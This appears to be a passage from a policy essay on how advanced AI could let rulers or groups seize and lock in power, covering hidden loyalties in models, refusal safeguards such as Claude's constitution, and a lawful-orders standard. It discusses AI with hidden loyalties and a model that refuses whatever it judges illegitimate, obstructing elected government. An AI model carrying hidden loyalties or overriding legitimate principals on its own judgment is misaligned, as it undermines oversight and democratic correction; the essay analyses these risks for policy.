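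Such a regime might also last much longer than past dictatorships, which often changed course after the dictator died. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in" (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's aims and enforce them indefinitely. Democracy is valuable even when majorities are unwise because people can correct their mistakes, and under such a regime they could lose that ability.

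All this depends on AI doing far more of a government's work than it does now. Armies would take years to replace most of their soldiers, and rival companies or countries might have equally capable systems. The danger is serious mainly because nobody could count on reversing it, so governments have reason to set rules while people still do these jobs.

The argument counts most directly against heads of government, including elected ones, because they already command armies and police and would only have to replace the people who might disobey. A company has no army, so its leaders would probably have to work through systems that others had bought, or help a politician in return for influence. The Pentagon's worry that Anthropic could alter Claude is a mild version of the fear of hidden loyalties. Taking control from the company would reduce that danger but leave more power with the president.

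The argument is weakest against independent experts, as long as elected politicians can change their powers, because these experts usually control neither soldiers nor AI models. That could change if one agency controlled all access to the best models, especially if the president could dismiss its leaders at will. An unelected council of experts with AI police would be as hard to remove as a dictator, even if its members took power with good intentions.

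Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic asks. This safeguard is valuable, but Anthropic could remove it. A law could make it more durable and apply it to every supplier.

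A model that refused whatever it considered illegitimate could also obstruct an elected government, so it would need a narrower standard, like the one for soldiers, who must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly unlawful ones. A contract for "any lawful use" could work similarly if independent courts had the final say on what is lawful. If the president's own lawyers decided instead, an AI soldier would carry out an order like Yoon's.
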